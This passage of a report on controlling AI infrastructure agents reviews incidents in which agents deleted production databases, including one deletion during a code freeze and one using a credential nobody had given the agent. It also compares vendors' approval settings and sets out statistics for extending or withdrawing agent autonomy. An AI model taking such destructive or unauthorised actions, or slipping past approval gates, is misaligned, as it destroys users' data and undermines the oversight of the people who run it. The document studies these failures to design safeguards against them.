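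| Changes afterwards | Separate databases; agent cannot write to production | Mandatory peer review for production access; staff training | Owner runs every command; independent backups; deletion protection | 48-hour delay on all deletions |

### Which designs would have prevented the deletions

A propose-only design would probably have prevented three of the four incidents. Lemkin would have refused to run a deletion during a freeze he had ordered. At AWS, an engineer would have had to delete the environment by hand and might well have looked for a smaller repair first. Grigorev had already accepted the agent's reasoning and might have typed the command, but Terraform would then have shown him a list of the resources it was about to destroy, including his database.

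In the PocketOS incident, unlike the others, the agent used a token that nobody had given it for its task. Withholding write credentials works only if the agent cannot find any in its files, settings or databases.

Under approve-then-execute, the outcome would have depended largely on what the approval request showed. Lemkin would have refused any change. Grigorev had in effect already approved a summary, so another would not have helped, but a list of the resources probably would have. At PocketOS, even the exact call contained only the word "volumeDelete" and an identifier beginning "3d2c42fb". A careful reviewer might have stopped at "Delete", but nothing in the call identified the volume as the production database.

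If Kiro had refused deletions even after approval, as AWS's newer operations agent does, the Cost Explorer interruption might not have happened.

A design that automates only low-risk changes should have blocked all four deletions or sent them to a person, but only if the software recognised them. They were database commands at Replit, a Terraform command at DataTalks.Club and a web request at PocketOS, and a filter that looked only for dangerous database commands would have missed the last two. The deletions are weak evidence against letting an agent restart a service or raise a memory limit on its own, because none of the agents did damage that way. The virtual machine that Microsoft's agent shut down is a closer example of that risk.

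Restrictions in the environment could have prevented each of these deletions or made it quick to undo. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's live data, a narrower role would have protected Cost Explorer, and a delay on API deletions would have let PocketOS restore its volume the same day. Grigorev later turned on AWS's deletion protection, which blocks deletion of a database while it is enabled. He notes that someone can still turn it off from the command line, so the agent's role should not include permission to do that.

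This approach has also worked in real incidents. Kaya and colleagues point out that at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, instructions failed to stop the agent and the data came back from a layer the agent could not reach. But Grigorev and Crane were lucky, since neither had arranged the copy that saved him or knew at first that it existed. Each had an outage of a day or more, which a gate could have prevented.

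### Why these cases give no incident rate

Reporters and readers are more likely to notice an agent that deletes a company's data in nine seconds than one that correctly adds a route. Coverage can also leave out how an incident ended or get details wrong. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still lists significant data loss and does not mention that Railway recovered the data. An article on Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, mentions the recovery but wrongly describes the deletion command as unauthenticated.

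Not all incidents end as well as these four. In July 2026, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and that backups had saved only part of the data. In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season of television (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). Newer models evidently still make such mistakes, but continuing reports could mean either that agents are no safer or that more people use them.

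Calculating a rate requires knowing how many changes agents make to production systems, and nobody has published that number. Four disasters in 10,000 changes would be one in 2,500, while four in 10 million would be one in 2.5 million. By the earlier break-even calculation, with the shop's $20 million orders database at stake, the higher rate would justify waiting eight minutes for approval and the lower rate half a second.

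Larger catalogues have the same problem. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but a count cannot show how often this happens. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent failures and vulnerabilities. In 336 of these, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 24% of those involved real harm. The share was 8% for agents that needed approval and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

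Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this difference in harm as strong evidence for approval gates. The difference may come largely from how each group's records reached the registry. Across the whole registry, only five of the 285 records from vulnerability reports and research demonstrations involved real harm, compared with 179 of the 202 from accidents and attacks in the field. The fully autonomous group contained 33 field records, and the approval-gated group contained only two.

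Public records describe almost no cases where a gate worked, because people seldom write a report about a rejected deletion. After an accident, it is also easy to name a control that would have prevented it. The same control may block useful repairs, but incident reports do not count the repairs that were blocked.

Some outages have nothing to do with agents. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials and the affected companies found no evidence linking the cluster of outages in November 2026, and that Microsoft ruled out AI and agents as the cause of its own.

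Companies that run agents could fill much of this gap from their own logs. They would need to count how many changes their agents proposed, how many were rejected by people, how many took effect, and how many later had to be reversed by engineers. Counting deletions separately would be especially useful, because thousands of safe restarts could otherwise make a dangerous agent look reliable.

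## Which permission designs are in use and how teams extend autonomy

Most infrastructure agents on sale in late 2026 start with read access or ask before each change. They differ more in how far customers can loosen those settings.

### What the products allow

Google Cloud's operations assistant, Gemini Cloud Assist, can investigate in the background without being asked. According to Google Cloud's *Set up Proactive Mode*, its background agents have their own identity, with read-only access to services such as monitoring and logging. The assistant can do more when a user is present, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist* states that it acts only with the user's explicit authorization. A feature called Agent Actions can create, update and delete resources, according to a directory listing for the *Gemini Cloud Assist* connector, which lets other AI tools use the assistant. Google therefore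 seems to allow deletions that the Amazon and Microsoft agents refuse.

Pulumi sells an infrastructure-as-code tool in which "pulumi preview" does a dry run and "pulumi up" makes the changes. Its agent, Neo, has three approval modes. In Review mode, the default, Neo asks before running a preview, running "pulumi up" or opening a pull request. In Balanced mode it asks only before "pulumi up", and in Auto mode it never asks. A separate setting determines whether Neo can use all of the user's permissions or only read, and Pulumi warns customers not to confuse this setting with the approval mode.

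For background tasks, Pulumi recommends combining read-only permission with automatic approval, so that Neo works unattended and finishes with a pull request. This design is propose-only, even though its approval setting is the loosest available. If pull requests merged automatically, it would no longer be propose-only. Neo could also bypass the gate in Balanced mode, because it can open a pull request there without asking.

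Akuity, a company founded by the creators of Argo CD, released a control layer for agents in September 2026. *Akuity gives AI agents a governed path into production* (Riley, 2026) reports that each agent acts with the identity and permissions of the person who connected it. The same approval gates apply to people and agents, and a policy layer can block actions that the person's permissions would allow. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for shared research computers, where agents run under the scientist's identity and need approval for actions that change the system's state. An agent that runs under an engineer's identity might also inherit the right to approve releases, including its own, unless a policy forbids it.

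| Product | Default | Most permissive setting |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Ops Agent | Reads only | Makes each change after approval; refuses deletions |
| Azure SRE Agent | Reads only until an administrator grants more; new incident plans are set to Autonomous | Makes changes without asking; delete commands stay blocked |
| Azure Container Apps debugging (preview) | Reads after asking; only proposes fixes | The same |
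| Gemini Cloud Assist | Background agents read only | Creates, updates and deletes resources with the user's authorization |
| Pulumi Neo | Has the user's permissions but asks before previews, deployments and pull requests | Never asks |
| HCP Terraform | Waits for someone to confirm each plan | Applies a successful plan at once |
| Akuity | Has the connecting person's permissions, with the same approval gates as for people | Anything that person may do, unless a policy blocks it |

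The Azure SRE Agent entry reflects documentation from June 2026. Agents inside monitoring tools also request approval before acting. In November, Microsoft added its agent to Grafana, a popular dashboard for system measurements, where it can act with the user's approval. Resolve AI's agent waits for approval before it silences an alert.

Azure's Review mode gives less protection than its name may suggest. Microsoft shows the Approve and Deny buttons only for Azure infrastructure operations, so the agent can send an email or post a message without asking unless the customer adds a hook or a tool policy. The agent can now also investigate systems on AWS. A customer can connect several AWS accounts, but they all share one set of tool approvals. If a team lets a tool run without approval in its test account, the tool can also run without approval in production, and only each account's own permissions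 keep the two environments separate.

None of these vendors publishes how many customers use each setting. A Microsoft engineer writes in a guide to web servers that customers typically start by letting the agent read and recommend, while their own staff or pipelines make the changes.

### How well researchers have tested these designs

In their audit of 22 language-model systems, Zhao and colleagues graded the evidence for each one as well as its authority to act.

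| Grade | Type of evaluation | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | None; the system is only a design | That the design is feasible |
| E1 | Constructed data or planted faults | How accurate the system is compared with others |
| E2 | Past production incidents, analysed offline | How it does on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | A user study or a deployment | That people use it |
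| E4 | A controlled comparison in production, measuring recovery and harm | Whether it improves outcomes |

A grade applies only to the part that researchers evaluated. If a company runs a data collector in production but tests the model's diagnoses on old incidents, the evidence for the diagnoses is still E2.

Twelve of the 22 systems reached E3, mostly for giving advice or investigating. Only Nissist and STRATUS could make changes. Nissist carries out steps from troubleshooting guides and reached E3 through a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS undoes its failed repairs and is at E1 because it has only benchmark results. Neither has a controlled comparison in production, and the only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found in the wider literature is for Narya, an older system.

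None of the systems in the audit was a supervised operator, which carries out each change after a person approves it, although AWS sells this design and Microsoft recommends it for production. The two systems with write authority acted on their own within fixed limits, and the rest changed nothing. The audit covers evaluations published up to August 2026, so it could not include products whose makers had published none.

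Whether people use or like an agent is a poor guide to whether they should trust its changes. D'Antonio and Xie report that on-call engineers in the 17-week AWS trial praised the agent after the first phase and wanted to keep it after the second, even though alert resolution times had begun to rise again. The engineers did catch at least one bad suggestion, a runbook step to check a log file that did not exist.

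### How much autonomy developers accept

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI involved in their work. Three language models sorted the 1,535 answers into five levels of AI autonomy, and researchers checked a sample. In 74% of the answers, the developer wanted at most an AI that acts only after a person signs off. Another 10% accepted an AI that acts unless someone stops it, and 16% accepted full automation. The median answer for infrastructure and operations work was sign-off, the same as for writing code.

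Developers with more experience with AI tools, or more tolerance for risk, accepted more AI autonomy. Years of building software made no clear difference. Developers were also more willing to let AI make decisions when a task was more mentally demanding. If the same is true of on-call work, engineers may be most inclined to hand over decisions during a complicated outage, when a wrong change could do the most damage.

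The autonomy people accept in principle may differ from what they allow in practice. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how much autonomy they granted for 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. The rest reflects how each person varied from task to task and measurement error. Results from the Microsoft survey were similar. The kind of task and the traits that Choudhuri and colleagues measured explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy, and including stable differences between individuals raised this to 49%.

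An agent's autonomy may depend more on who configured it than on what it does. When engineers rotate on call, one might also approve a proposal that the next would refuse. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree which actions need approval, instead of leaving this to each person's habits.

Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more cautious. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers who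 inspected diffs were more careful with destructive commands and with changes to infrastructure and production settings, perhaps because a diff gave them something concrete to check.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. The survey asked what made respondents more likely to grant a request.

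| Condition | Share more likely to grant permission |
|---|---|
| The agent only reads | 98.1% |
| It works in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| Its access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| The person trusts the tool or its vendor | 57.0% |
| Safeguards constrain risky actions | 55.1% |

Limits on what the agent could reach swayed more people than trust in its maker did. This fits the case for restricting the agent's environment, but it shows only what makes people comfortable, which may not keep them safe. Of those asked, 56.1% would never grant an agent administrator access to the machine, and 23.4% would never let one delete anything.

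When Wu and colleagues asked what would earn an agent more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned being able to see, limit or undo the agent's actions. A more accurate model would therefore meet only some of what respondents wanted. One developer, for example, wanted it to be hard for the agent to cause a large failure that nobody noticed.

### Two to four weeks of observation

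Microsoft advises customers to start an agent in Review mode, watch its recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch the triggers for patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. This advice predates Microsoft's decision to make Autonomous the default for incident plans. A customer who now accepts that default skips the observation period.

The advice is broadly sensible because it extends autonomy one trigger at a time, based on evidence from the customer's own systems. But it measures that evidence in weeks rather than by the number of actions the team has seen, which is what matters.

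Suppose that each action has the same chance *p* of doing harm, independently of the others. The chance that *n* actions in a row are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 20 harmless actions the bound is about 14%, and after 300 it is about 1%. When the number of actions *n* is more than about 30, 3/*n* is a good approximation. The bound is the highest harm rate that is still plausible given the record, and the actual rate may be far lower.

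| How often the pattern occurs | Actions in four weeks | Upper bound after four clean weeks | Time needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 4 | 53% | Nearly 6 years |
| Once a day | 28 | 10% | 10 months |
| Ten times a day | 280 | 1.1% | 30 days |

Four weeks is therefore a reasonable test for a very frequent action and almost no test for a weekly one.

The more a mistake would cost, the more clean actions a team needs to see before it removes the gate. With the online shop's figures from the break-even example, including $200,000 for a harmful change, a 20-minute wait for a sleeping engineer is no longer worthwhile once the harm rate is below 10%. The team needs about 30 clean actions to show that. If the engineer answers in three minutes, the threshold is 1.5% and the team needs about 200 clean actions. For a change that could destroy the $20 million orders database, even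 a 20-minute wait is worthwhile until the team has seen about 3,000. A team is unlikely to collect that many, so it should keep the gate or make the data recoverable.

The same record could therefore justify automatic execution at night but not during the day. However, a harmful change might go unnoticed for longer at night and do more damage, which would raise the number of clean actions required before automating.

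### Why an approval record can overstate safety

The formula assumes that the team knows which actions were harmful. Microsoft's test is whether people consistently approve a pattern, but people also approve bad changes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

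The record is weaker evidence when the team misses harmful changes. If the team notices only a share *d* of them, the bound rises from *p*<sub>max</sub> to *p*<sub>max</sub>/*d*. After 300 apparently clean actions, the bound is 2% if the team notices half of the harmful changes and 20% if it notices only 5%, about the share that Anthropic's testers blocked late in a session. Checking whether each service was healthy an hour and a day after the change would strengthen the record more than collecting more approvals.

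A team can also make the opposite mistake by counting only the changes that ran. If an engineer rejected two dangerous proposals out of 300, the other 298 may all have run harmlessly, but in Autonomous mode the agent would have carried out the two dangerous ones as well. The record has to include every proposal that a person rejected or corrected, along with the reason. Many teams may lack this data, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

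Repeated actions may not be independent. If the 300 restarts happened during ten outages, they are closer to ten observations than to 300, and the bound for ten is 26%. A quiet month is also weak evidence of how the agent will behave during a sale or after its vendor replaces the model.

A team can also promote a bad pattern by luck. A pattern that does harm 10% of the time has a 12% chance of getting through 20 actions without an incident. If a team watches 50 such patterns for 20 actions each and promotes every one with no incidents, it will promote about six. To guard against this, it can test the patterns that pass on a second set of actions before removing the gate.

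Finally, the new setting may permit more than the record covers. An engineer may have approved 30 restarts, but Azure's run mode applies to the whole trigger. Microsoft says the same symptom may lead its agent to restart a service in one case and add capacity in another. Once the trigger is Autonomous, the agent can choose a repair that nobody has watched it make. To limit the agent to restarts, the team can add a hook that denies every other change. Azure evaluates hooks before run modes, so the denial still applies in Autonomous mode.

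### Shadow running and limited trials

Zhao and colleagues recommend testing an agent on past incidents first, then running it in shadow mode, where it investigates live alerts and records what it would have done while engineers make the repairs. If the engineers don't see the agent's proposals until afterwards, the team can compare those proposals with decisions the engineers made independently. Review mode doesn't allow this comparison because the engineer sees the agent's answer before forming a view.

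For the checkout failure, the shadow record might show that the agent would have raised the memory limit 40 seconds after the alert, while the engineer rolled back the release 15 minutes later. Both repairs would have worked, so a person has to judge whether a difference is an error. Shadow running also cannot show how the agent's change would have affected the system, because the change was never applied.

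A limited trial, or canary, tests the agent on a small part of production. The first action it covers should be frequent, so that evidence builds up quickly. The action should also be reversible, to limit the harm from mistakes, and easy for software to check. For example, an online shop might let the agent restore a previous memory limit on one minor service during office hours, with an automatic reversal if errors rise. If that goes well, the shop could add more services, then nights, and finally the checkout service. Each step needs its own evidence, because results from a minor service may not carry over to one that takes every order.

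A team could also compare two designs directly by randomly assigning suitable incidents to either automatic execution or approval, then measuring recovery times and harmful changes in each group. This would be E4 evidence. A clear difference in recovery times might appear within a few dozen incidents, but harmful changes are much rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 5% to 2.5%, the trial would need about 900 changes in each group, which a cloud provider could collect but most of its customers could not.

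### Taking autonomy away again

Zhao and colleagues treat each promotion as a decision that the team can reverse. They propose that the team track how often people overrule the agent, how often it has to roll back its changes, and how often it meets incidents outside its approved range. If the agent starts taking actions that its evidence does not support, or the monitoring data it relies on changes, it returns to shadow mode until it passes the replay and canary tests again. A new model, tool or set of permissions should prompt the same review, even if nothing has gone wrong.

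After a harmful action, the team should immediately require approval for the pattern that led to it, because this only adds some waiting while the team looks for the cause. One harmful action in 300 raises the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions only from 1% to about 1.6%, but the incident may have revealed a flaw that will recur whenever the same conditions return, as when Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine after its logging service failed. On Azure, requiring approval means changing the trigger itself, not just the global setting.

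Once the team has fixed the cause, it can replay the incident to check that the agent now behaves differently. If the fix changed the model or its instructions, the earlier record describes a different agent, so the count of clean actions should restart from zero. If the fix only added a rule that blocks the harmful action, the earlier record remains more useful, because the agent's other choices have not changed.
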